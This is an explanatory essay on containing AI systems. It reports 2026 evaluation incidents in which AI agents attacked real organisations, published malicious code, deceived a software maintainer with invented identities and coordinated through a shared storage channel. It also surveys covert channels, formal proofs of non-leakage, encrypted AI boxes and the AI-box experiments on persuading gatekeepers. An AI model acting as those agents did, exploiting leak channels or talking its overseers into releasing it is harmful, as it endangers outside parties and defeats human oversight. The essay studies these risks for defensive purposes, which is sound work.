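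The monitor Schneider describes stops a program before the forbidden step, so an alert that arrives afterwards is not enforcement in his sense. On 11 July, the first leak of confidential data from Hugging Face came three minutes after an agent's last preparation. A team that took half an hour to respond could not have prevented that leak, but it could have cut short the break-in, which lasted three days.

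OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which would have been early enough. This retrospective assessment is encouraging, but for its review of past runs, OpenAI had tuned its monitor to detect the behaviour seen in this incident. If the deployed system has the same tuning, it may do less well on a different kind of attack.

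### A connection that nobody knew was open

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models might have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model gained access to the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four of the six runs.

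The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside firm that builds such tests, supplied the environment. Anthropic intended the network to be sealed and told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models reached real systems without having to defeat any barrier, and used basic methods on them.

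This is a failure of the second condition. Even a perfect hypervisor and kernel would not have stopped the connection, because nobody had set them to block it. A single attempt to reach a public website from inside the environment before the runs began might have revealed the mistake.

The earliest of the three incidents took place in April, but Anthropic did not find it until about three months later. The two organisations it had managed to contact by the end of July had not detected anything either. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

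A fourth case, from January 2026, came to light in August after going unnoticed for about seven months. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explains in a later assessment that it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and that the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including this one. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious as these.

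The office of US Rep. Casar wrote in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support this criticism, since Anthropic started looking only after another company's disclosure.

Anthropic's first explanation was that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. The prompt had told them they were in a simulation, practice networks often contain realistic details, and one fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The models did often write in their reasoning that what they had found was simulated.

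In the later assessment, Anthropic withdrew the strongest form of this claim and admitted that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from what they wrote. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the task. Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems then ran, repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of that transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A third model, an internal prototype, first concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped of its own accord, but on most reruns it continued the attack.

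A barrier should work regardless of what the model believes. A firewall that blocked every outside address would have stopped all of these runs at the first connection. The model's reasoning matters when there is no barrier, or when the monitor is an AI that reads what the model writes. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind, meant for reviewing runs afterwards, on the old transcripts. They caught the other cases but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning that nothing was real misled them too. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

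Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company has since moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes. It has also deployed a classifier that looks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access and, when it finds either, blocks the action and ends the task. The company found several other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used when it checked its recent internal evaluations, but none led to a breach of anything outside.

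Anthropic now also asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.
- The only permitted connection is to the model itself, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.
- Testers should confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.
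- The prompt should instruct the model not to use the internet, in place of telling it that it has no access.

The last of these changes is small but good. A statement about the environment becomes false if someone misconfigures it, and the model may then conclude from the statement that a real company is imaginary. An instruction still applies despite the mistake, although it is not a barrier because it works only if the model obeys it.

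### A permitted connection

The *Incident Report* from AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted challenges on two simulated networks. The incident involved no broken barrier and no mistake about the network. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it too.

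In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases only someone's vigilance prevented harm.

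As far as AISI can tell, no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, and the network enforced the rule its operators had set, but that rule did not cover the danger. AISI had expected agents to use the internet to fetch tools, and had not expected them to use it to deceive strangers. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

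AISI noticed the problem itself on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so it lasted about three days, compared with months in Anthropic's case. But nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, and an agent that had sent its messages over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

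AISI is building finer network controls into these tests, so that agents can reach what they need without full network access. It will also require staff to justify internet access each time, monitor evaluations as they run, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Some prompts had contained errors that left an agent believing it could succeed only by going beyond the task, but agents sometimes went beyond the task even when they had all the instructions they needed.

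Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on 4 August, the day AISI made its incident public.

Finer controls will help, but they run into the same difficulty as "cause no harm". An agent that may download a tool from a code-hosting site can often use the same site to write to the tool's maintainers. A rule can allow reading and forbid writing if the monitor can distinguish them. But if the test requires the agent to write to the site, someone has to judge what it writes, and a two-state table is no longer enough.

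### Misconfiguration, defeat and failure rates

A misconfigured sandbox and a defeated one look the same to the victim, but they provide different evidence about the model. The OpenAI agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws, so operators now have to assume that similar models can find and exploit such flaws in other software. The Anthropic cases show that models will use an open connection, sometimes at great length, but they provide little evidence about whether those models could have broken through a closed one.

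A sandbox that nobody has attacked has not been tested. AISI's virtual machines contained its agents, but the agents already had internet access, so they had no obvious reason to try to get out. Similarly, the claim that Anthropic's models did not try to escape does not show that the sandbox would have stopped them.

An operator can correct a wrong setting in minutes and check it automatically before each run. An unknown flaw in a trusted component may remain after any amount of checking, so the operator has to use fewer trusted components or arrange the barriers so that one flaw is not enough for an escape.

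Anthropic's count of six runs in 141,006 (about one in 23,500) and AISI's count of 10 in 122 (about 8 per cent) measure different things, so they do not show that AISI's sandbox was two thousand times worse. AISI gave every agent internet access and then counted what the agents did with it. Anthropic counted breaches across a large collection of runs, many of which may have had no open connection to find. Anthropic's first count was also incomplete, as the fourth case showed.

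The totals also combine very different models. Of the 19 actions at AISI, Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent). In a simulated exercise that Anthropic based on its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A rate measured on one model is a poor guide to the next, which may behave better or be more capable.

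The choice of tasks can also affect how often a model tries to cheat. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face incident. These were 22 per cent of the tasks, but OpenAI found that they made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. With the same model and sandbox, an evaluation containing only solvable tasks might have produced far fewer attempts to cheat.

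The runs were also not independent. At OpenAI, an agent that found a way to the internet could tell the others, and at AISI, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The calculation about a box on the Moon assumed the same chance of escape every month, but in a shared environment the chance may stay very low until one agent succeeds and then rise sharply for the rest.

A thousand independent runs without an escape would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of escape is below about 0.3 per cent per run. Over tens of thousands of runs, there could still be dozens of escapes. The bound also applies only to runs of the same model, on the same kinds of task, in the same environment.

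Anthropic recommends a more direct test, in which the model tries to escape from the sandbox before it is evaluated there, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A failed escape attempt is better evidence that the sandbox works than a run in which the model never tried to escape. But testers have to repeat the test for each new model, because a stronger one may find a flaw that its predecessor missed.

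## Information that leaves by unintended channels

A sandbox can hold a program securely and still let information out. If the program's behavior affects anything outsiders can observe, the program may be able to signal to them. An escape test would not reveal this, because the program never leaves the sandbox.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program, such as one that prepares tax returns. The program could harm the customer by giving wrong answers or by passing the data to its owner. Wrong answers give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no trace. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except the customer.

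Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- **Storage channels** are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a file.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs the program is supposed to produce. His example is the bill, which the owner has to receive and which could have data encoded in it.
- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information at all. The program's effect on how busy the computer is belongs here.

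Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly, for any route that carries information but wasn't designed to, so they count many storage channels as covert. The internal package service that OpenAI's agents used as a message board was a storage channel, because one agent could leave text there for another to read.

A faint signal does no harm if nobody is trying to decode it. In Lampson's example, the program's owner is waiting to receive the signal. A boxed AI may have no such accomplice, but developers often run many copies of a model at once, and the copies at OpenAI did communicate with each other.

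The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information and would have to be forbidden. He therefore allowed calls to programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The operating system has to be trusted, so its developers must find and block every channel through it. He doubted that there was any rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

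Lampson proposed that the customer, rather than the program, should decide what goes into legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer can work out the bill from a published price list. To control system load, the operating system would have to hold the program to a pattern of activity fixed in advance, slowing it down or adding pointless work where necessary. Lampson called this conceptually straightforward but possibly inefficient, and suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might limit its rate instead.

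According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that operators could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

### Timing and physical emissions

Timing channels are a class of covert channel that is especially hard to close. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines a timing channel as one that carries information by when something happens rather than by what happens. Programs on one computer compete for the same hardware, so one program's activity can change how long another takes. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) points out that memory protection, which stops programs from reading each other's data, does not prevent this interference.

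The other class is physical emissions. A computer's power use, heat, sound and radio waves can all depend on what it is computing. Moving the AI to a separate computer removes the timing channels that come from a shared processor, but not these emissions.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* observes that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. The flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited were mistakes, which engineers can correct once they know about them. But a processor that runs faster when it reuses recent data is working as designed, and closing the channel this creates may require giving up some speed.

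### A definition of no leakage

Listing leaks, as Lampson did, cannot prove that none are missing. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined the goal, called noninterference, without referring to any particular channel. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. For a sandbox, this means that outsiders observe the same things whatever the confined program does.

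For the formula, let *w* be any sequence of actions by the confined program and the outsiders together. Let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with the confined program's actions deleted, and let view(*w*) be everything the outsiders observe. The system has noninterference if, for every *w*,

view(*w*) = view(purge(*w*)).

Suppose the confined program and an outsider share a machine that dispenses numbered tickets. The program takes three, and then the outsider takes one and gets number 4. If the program's actions are purged, the outsider gets number 1 instead. The machine therefore leaks information, although the program sent no message and broke no access rule. Giving each a separate machine would prevent the leak, because the outsider would get number 1 in both cases.

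A monitor of the kind Schneider analysed cannot enforce noninterference because it observes only one run, which is also why it cannot enforce the rule against revealing what a file contains. If the outsider gets number 4 after the program has taken three tickets, the machine may have leaked the program's activity, or it may always begin at 4 for outsiders, and one run cannot show which. The textbook chapter *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* notes for this reason that nobody can capture such properties "by simply outlawing certain behaviours". A monitor could enforce a ban on shared ticket machines, but only if somebody had already identified the machine as a channel.

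The alternative is to prove something about the system that surrounds the program. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out conditions on single steps that together guarantee noninterference for every run:

1. If two states of the system look the same to outsiders, outsiders get the same outputs in both.
2. If two states look the same to outsiders, and the same action then happens in both, the resulting states also look the same.
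3. No action by the confined program changes how the state looks to outsiders.

A run and its purged version start from the same state. The third condition keeps the two looking alike whenever the confined program acts, and the second does so whenever an outsider acts. The first condition then ensures that their outputs never differ. An examiner can check these conditions for each operation the operating system offers without knowing anything about the confined program. Turing's and Rice's theorems don't rule this out, because the examiner is judging one particular operating system, whose developers wrote it to be checkable.

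Complete noninterference would make the box useless, since no answer could come out. Rushby's main subject is policies that allow information to flow only through a named intermediary. His example is a machine that encrypts messages before sending them over a public network. Everything must pass through either the encryption unit or a bypass for the addresses. For an AI, the intermediary could be a program or a person that inspects each answer. The proof would show that nothing reaches the outside except through the inspector. Specifying what the inspector must do is a separate problem, as Rushby says of the encryption unit.

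### The proof for seL4

The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, a microkernel (an operating-system kernel reduced to the most basic services). Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2013) that it enforces a version of noninterference between partitions, the separate compartments into which it divides a computer. Earlier proofs for other kernels covered a hand-written model, but this one covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code.

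The proof assumes that all software outside the kernel is hostile from the moment the system has started, that the hostile programs cooperate, and that they know the kernel's code and configuration. A partition can hold an entire copy of Linux with all its applications, and no flaw in that software would weaken the guarantee. These assumptions suit an untrusted AI well, because nobody has to predict what it will try.

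Murray and colleagues' proof about the seL4 kernel took 21 months and about 51 person-months, on top of some 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the kernel does what its specification says. They found channels that surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so the effect of one partition giving up a reference could depend on whether other partitions held references to the same object. They required a particular arrangement when the system starts, then proved that it was enough to prevent this. This is good evidence that proof reveals channels that expert reviewers miss.

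The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The processor behaves as the formal model predicts.
- The few hundred lines of assembly code and the code that starts the machine are correct.
- Devices do not read or write memory on their own, without going through the processor.
- Partitions cannot receive interrupts from devices and have to keep checking them instead.
- The machine has a single processor, and nobody has tampered with it.

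The 2013 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on some processors, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler.

The rule about devices matters for AI because the graphics processors that run large models normally read and write memory on their own. It would be easier to use seL4 for the machine that runs a model's commands than for the machines that hold the model.

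The seL4 proof that secrets do not leak holds only for channels in its hardware model, and timing channels are not covered. The proof assumes that the model includes every relevant channel, but seL4's list of assumptions includes the comment, "We know this not to be the case." In 2013 Murray and colleagues thought that nobody could fully exclude timing channels on ordinary modern hardware, and that the best option was to reduce their capacity.

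### Work on timing protection

Trustworthy Systems, the research group in Sydney behind seL4, is trying to prevent leaks through timing with a method called time protection, which has three main parts. The kernel gives each partition its own share of the larger caches, which are fast memories that hold recently used data. When the processor switches between partitions, the kernel resets the smaller caches and other hidden state. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing.

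This works only if the processor lets software reset all the hidden state that can leak information. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* concludes from earlier tests that complete protection is not possible on present hardware. The group's partners at ETH Zurich have therefore designed an extra instruction that resets this state, and built it into a processor based on RISC-V, an open standard. A working group is considering whether to add the instruction to the standard.

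The work stopped when a grant ran out and restarted in January 2025 with German government funding. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) explains why the group abandoned its first approach to the proof. The group had planned to record every memory address that the kernel touches and show that each one belongs to the right partition. But many existing proofs depended on certain operations changing nothing, which was no longer true once every access added to the record. The group repaired some of the resulting breakages, but more than 685 remained. According to the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), where Sison spoke, a new approach has removed the main cause of the breakages, and the verification is "ongoing". The group has also built ways for one partition to send data to another without opening a timing channel in the opposite direction.

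Other researchers are trying to prove what a processor reveals through timing. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for checking a chip's design against a contract that lists the permitted leaks. A common contract lets a program's timing reveal only the memory addresses it uses, the branches it takes, and the values it gives to instructions whose running time varies. This helps the careful author of an encryption program, who can keep secret values out of all three, but it helps much less against an untrusted program, which can use particular addresses and branches so that an observer notices them. Even a broad list of timing leaks doesn't cover physical emissions. *SCHERI* (2026), a processor-security paper from September, explicitly excludes power use and electromagnetic radiation.

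### How much a slow leak can carry

Operators who cannot close a channel can try to slow it down, for example by adding noise. Noise lowers the channel's capacity, the number of bits per second it can reliably carry. But Lampson noted that a sender can still encode a message so that it gets through reliably, however small the sender's effect on the receiver, as long as that effect is not zero.

The US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, classed a covert channel as high-bandwidth if it carried more than 100 bits per second. Many older computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a system could hardly count as secure if it leaked information as fast as a terminal displayed text. The Orange Book treated channels below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings, but recommended that systems be able to record the use of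 any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

The table applies these rates to a 256-bit encryption key and to the weights of a model with ten billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter.

| Capacity | Amount per day | Time to leak the key | Time to leak the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 1.08 megabytes | Under 3 seconds | About 51 years |
| 1 bit per second | 10.8 kilobytes | About 4 minutes | About 5,100 years |
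| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 1.08 kilobytes | About 43 minutes | About 51,000 years |

A channel that leaks one bit per second releases 86,400 bits a day, which is 10.8 kilobytes, or about 1,800 words of uncompressed English. Limiting the channel to this rate would stop a large model from copying itself out through it, but a password, a short program or a page of instructions could still get out. Even one bit is enough to tell the receiver to begin something that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand.

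Channel capacities also add up across copies of a model. If a thousand copies each leaked a different part of the weights at one bit per second, the whole file would leak in about five years. A leak rate that is acceptable for one sandbox may therefore be too high for a laboratory that runs thousands.

The Defense Department set its 1985 thresholds out of concern about people stealing classified documents, and the harm from that kind of theft grows roughly with the amount stolen. A message from a capable AI might do harm out of proportion to its length, so the thresholds are little help in deciding how much an AI could safely leak. They are more useful for protecting the weights, because the weights are a file of known size and the operators can calculate how long it would take to leak.

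### The leakproof world

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered creating AI systems inside a simulated world, with no information passing in or out. The simulation keeps information out because a system that knows nothing about people would find it harder to manipulate them. Chalmers concluded that a completely leakproof world is impossible or pointless, because the systems are of no use or interest unless people can at least observe them, and whatever people observe has leaked out.

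Chalmers's argument is correct about complete isolation, and it matches the formula, because a box with perfect noninterference looks the same from outside whether it holds an AI or nothing. Designers therefore have to let some information out, but they can choose how much, and leaks need not be equally dangerous. An observer who learns only whether a test succeeded receives one bit, while one who watches the simulated world for a year receives far more, much of which its inhabitants might have arranged for the observer to see.

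Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) connected the problem with Lampson's work. It defined AI confinement as keeping an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless those in charge have authorised the exchange. Allowing authorised exchanges avoids Chalmers's dilemma, but somebody then has to decide what to authorise. Yampolskiy proposed restricting the questions people may ask the system. He has since described such methods as temporary measures at best.

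*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy, sets requirements for a container in which developers can test an AI of human-level ability or more without knowing its abilities or motives beforehand. Tests must be safe, so the AI must not be able to copy itself to the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous. They must also be reliable, so the AI must not be able to tamper with the test environment. Lampson's customer did not need this second requirement. A container that leaked no secrets would still fail to meet it if the AI could alter the record of its own test.

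### Running the AI under encryption

Six years earlier, Christiano had proposed a box that relies on cryptography in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). He wanted to use an untrusted AI to design a trustworthy one, and optimistically assumed that people could automatically certify that a design was safe.

The proposal uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version works for addition. The owner of the data hides 3 by adding a secret 50 and hides 4 by adding a secret 70, then gives a stranger 53 and 74. The stranger adds them to get 127. The owner subtracts 120, the sum of the two secret numbers, and gets 7, which the stranger never learned. A fully homomorphic scheme supports both addition and multiplication, any number of times, which is enough for any computation of a fixed length. Craig Gentry published the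 first such scheme in 2009.

An encrypted box would work as follows:

1. On a small isolated machine, the operators generate a public key, which encrypts, and a private key, which decrypts. The private key stays there.
2. They encrypt the AI and any data it needs with the public key.
3. A large computer without the private key runs the encrypted AI for a number of steps that the operators have fixed in advance. Every intermediate result stays encrypted.
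4. The encrypted answer goes to the isolated machine, which decrypts it.

The safety check can itself run under encryption as the last part of step 3. If the AI's design fails the check, the answer decrypts to a blank.

The large computer performs the same operations in the same order whatever the AI is thinking, so its running time and pattern of memory use reveal nothing about the AI's thoughts. The numbers it handles look random to anyone without the private key. This gives a weaker form of noninterference, in which what outsiders observe may vary with the AI's thoughts, but no efficient method can detect the difference. The guarantee depends on unproved assumptions about hard mathematical problems, but it would still hold if an intruder copied everything on the large computer. The AI also could not escape through a flaw in the operating system, because it cannot choose what the computer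 does next.

The private key becomes the most important secret in the arrangement, because whoever holds it can decrypt the AI itself as well as its answer. The trusted computing base therefore includes the isolated machine and the people with access to it, which is much smaller than a base consisting of a cluster of servers.

Encryption also hides the AI from its operators, so the monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic use to read a model's reasoning as it works would be unable to do so. The box also protects only what happens after step 2, and a present-day model has already run many times by then, during training. If a model might become dangerous in training, the developers would have to train it under encryption too.

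Once the isolated machine decrypts the answer, encryption no longer protects against a persuasive letter or a harmful blueprint. The AI chooses the answer's content, and the answer's length limits how much information it can send. If many designs would pass the safety check, the AI can also send information by choosing among them. Christiano's proposal therefore depends on the check and on limits to the permitted answers to address these risks.

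Running a model on encrypted data is very slow. In *THOR* (2025), Jungho Moon and colleagues ran BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, on an encrypted text of 128 word fragments. It took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. The same calculation takes a few milliseconds without encryption, so encryption made it roughly a hundred thousand times slower. At that rate, work that normally takes an AI an hour would take more than eleven years.

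Moon and colleagues were protecting a customer's text from the company that runs the model, so they encrypted the text and left the weights readable. Christiano's box has to encrypt the weights as well, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. Better software and specialised chips will reduce the slowdown, but even after a thousandfold improvement on the 2025 figure, a calculation that takes an hour without encryption would still take about four days. Developers might accept that delay for one short and very important calculation, but they could not test or use a current large model this way in 2026.

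## Yudkowsky's box experiment and the human gatekeeper

Even if a box is secure, someone has to read its output. If that person can also release the system, it may be able to escape by persuading them, without needing a flaw in the software. Yudkowsky objected to the 2002 sealed-hardware proposal on the grounds that a dangerous AI would convince its programmers it was safe. He set out to test the claim that a mind well above human level, using only a text terminal, could persuade a person to release it even if that person had firmly decided to refuse.

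Nobody had an AI far above human level to test, so Yudkowsky played the AI himself. If a human player could persuade a determined gatekeeper to let the AI out, a more capable mind presumably could too. But a human player's failure would reveal little about a mind far above human level. Yudkowsky therefore conceded too much when he wrote at the time that, if the AI player had turned out to have no chance, that would have been a fair answer to the question.

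### The rules

The two players meet in a private text chat for an agreed time, with a recommended minimum of two hours. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays them a small sum. Yudkowsky set out the other rules in a protocol:

- The AI player may lie and manipulate within the game, but may not offer or threaten anything outside it. The AI can promise the gatekeeper the moon, but the person playing it can't promise $100 after the game.
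- Only a deliberate, voluntary release counts. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not.
- The gatekeeper may refuse for good reasons, bad reasons or no reason, and may drop out of character, but must keep talking until the time is up.
- The gatekeeper has sole authority over the release. They may not consult friends or make the AI argue before a committee. If they ask for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.
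- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky wrote the protocol after the first two games. In those games, the players had agreed only to secrecy and a two-hour minimum, but he says he followed the rules he later wrote for the AI player.

### Blueprints and source code

A win for the gatekeeper is weak evidence that containment would have held, because under the protocol the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper decides to let it go. The AI player does not win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a complex blueprint for a molecular factory or to let it send requests to any website, though a real AI could use either to escape. In one later game, the AI player lost after two hours and twenty minutes. By then, in the game's scenario, it had access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and live video from people's phones, and nanobots it had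 designed were loose in the atmosphere.

The protocol favors the AI player much more when the gatekeeper wants to inspect the system. The gatekeeper may say they are examining the source code, but the AI player decides what they find. Yudkowsky reasons that an AI this advanced could rewrite its own code and manipulate how its thoughts appear. The AI player also decides the result when the gatekeeper tests something the AI has produced, such as a cancer cure.

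This in effect assumes that no check of the AI or its designs can be trusted. In the game, the gatekeeper has only the AI's word, though they can still answer that they don't care what the code contains. A gatekeeper with a formal proof and a small proof checker they understood would be in a better position.

### The games

Yudkowsky announced the first two games to a mailing list in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002). He had played against Nathan Russell in March with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July with $20. Both gatekeepers let him out. McFadzean had gone into his game knowing that Russell had given in, but he could not imagine doing the same.

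People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing the AI. By his own account in 2008, he checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. He won the first, lost the other two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He had disclosed nothing about his method except that it involved no especially clever trick.

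That makes three releases in five games. If every game had the same independent chance of ending in a release, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. Five games are too few to tell whether gatekeepers usually hold out or almost always give in.

A player known as Tuxedage lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. Later that year he persuaded a gatekeeper called SoundLogic to release him, as Tuxedage reports in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. The other win in the title was a game he played as gatekeeper. He then lost two games as the AI, each paying him $300 for a loss and $750 for a win. He later won once more as the AI, for a total of two wins in five games in that role.

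Before the two defeats, he put his chances of winning at 90 and 85 per cent, while his opponents put them at 2 per cent and under 1 per cent. If his estimates had been right, he would have had about a 1.5 per cent chance of losing both games. But he gave the 90 per cent estimate before agreeing to a rule change. His opponent in that game, Alexei, wanted the gatekeeper to decide the facts of the imagined world. Alexei could then declare, for example, that the AI's builders had ignored safety, so the AI was almost certainly dangerous.

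Alexei believed afterwards that he would have lost under the original rules. If he was right, the result depended partly on who controlled the evidence. In a real box, control of the evidence depends on how well people can check the system.

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, software engineer Datawitch describes releasing a housemate, Ra, who played the AI, after about four hours. They had no money at stake and had not announced the game publicly beforehand. Datawitch at first did not think the game was worth two hours, because losing seemed impossible.

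### What the results are worth

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but a few anecdotes may be enough for his stated purpose. He told a critic on 7 July 2002 that some people could not imagine anything an AI might say that would make them release it, and that he wanted to show they were wrong. One release by such a person refutes their prediction and suggests that failing to think of a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists. Alexei drew the same lesson from a game he won.

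The games can't show how often gatekeepers fail, which anyone designing a real box needs to know. The players volunteered, and people may be less likely to write up a game in which the gatekeeper simply refused for two hours. Readers who commented on Datawitch's account mentioned unreported wins of their own. One commenter offered to play gatekeeper, staking $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. An AI player with more than a one in eleven chance of winning would profit on average from that bet.

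The early games are also weak evidence because little was at stake. Russell and McFadzean gave up $10 and $20 by releasing Yudkowsky, and both knew that no dangerous machine was on the other end. The later gatekeeper who gave in with thousands of dollars at risk is harder to dismiss. A real gatekeeper would have far more reason to refuse, but might also have more reason to agree, since a real AI might have the cure that a human player can only pretend to have.

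*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* casts doubt on the games' results by comparing them with prisons. Guards seldom release anyone voluntarily, even when the prisoner is cleverer than they are, and the essay's author doubts that Yudkowsky could talk a guard into freeing him within a few hours. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who expects the same success rate outside the game. But a prison guard usually has no right to release a prisoner and works among colleagues who would notice, whereas the protocol lets one person decide alone. Those arrangements may explain the low rate of releases from prison as much as the guards' resistance to persuasion does.

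### The case for secrecy and the case against

When a reader asked for the transcripts, Yudkowsky said he didn't want people reading them and deciding that they would not have been convinced. He thought that without a transcript, people would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He added, apparently as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives complete control of a computer). The protocol also mentions that an AI player may have used tricks they would be embarrassed to defend in public.

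The first reason is somewhat persuasive. A method that worked on one gatekeeper may have targeted that person's weaknesses, so a reader who is unmoved by it learns little about their own weaknesses. Datawitch adds that the conversation included private matters and would have gone differently without an expectation of privacy.

Still, secrecy prevents outsiders from ruling out more ordinary explanations. The gatekeeper might have wanted other people to take the danger of AI more seriously, or the players might have made a deal outside the game. One of Datawitch's readers suggested that a trusted third party read the log and report only whether such things had happened. Tuxedage had already let other people read the logs of two of his games, and they confirmed that the players had followed the rules, although one of those readers was Alexei, his previous opponent. Hal Finney (2002) proposed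 questioning the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how committed they were to refusing. That would help with doubts about the gatekeeper's sincerity but wouldn't show what happened in the chat.

Secrecy also makes it harder for future gatekeepers to prepare. The anonymous gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage thought there was a large chance Tuxedage would have won if he had not described his general approach in earlier posts. Tuxedage agreed that publishing those hints had hurt him. People who guard a real system would presumably want to study every known attempt, so secrecy makes the experiment less useful to them, even though it makes the results more impressive to sceptics.

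### More than one gatekeeper

Critics reply that no sensible operator would run a box the way the protocol does. A sensible operator would require several people to agree before releasing the AI, build in breaks and a waiting period, and have reviewers read the transcript without talking to the AI, which need not know they exist. Some reviewers could look only for lies, and different gatekeepers could question separate copies of the AI that share no memory.

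How much a committee of gatekeepers helps depends on whether any one member can release the AI alone. Suppose the AI has a 60 per cent chance of persuading each member, independently of the others. If the lock opens only when all three members turn a key, the chance of release is about 22 per cent. If each member can open the lock alone and has only promised not to, the chance is about 94 per cent. The real figures would be closer together, because an argument that persuades one member will tend to persuade the others. Yudkowsky lists both kinds of committee on his page among variants that other people might test, and says he had no time to test them himself.

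When asked whether releasing Tuxedage still seemed right, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought it did not, and described a "phase" of wanting to let the AI out. This is the best evidence for a waiting period, since a rule delaying every release by a few days might have kept Tuxedage in the box. The protocol makes such a rule impossible because the AI player can skip the delay with a single sentence.

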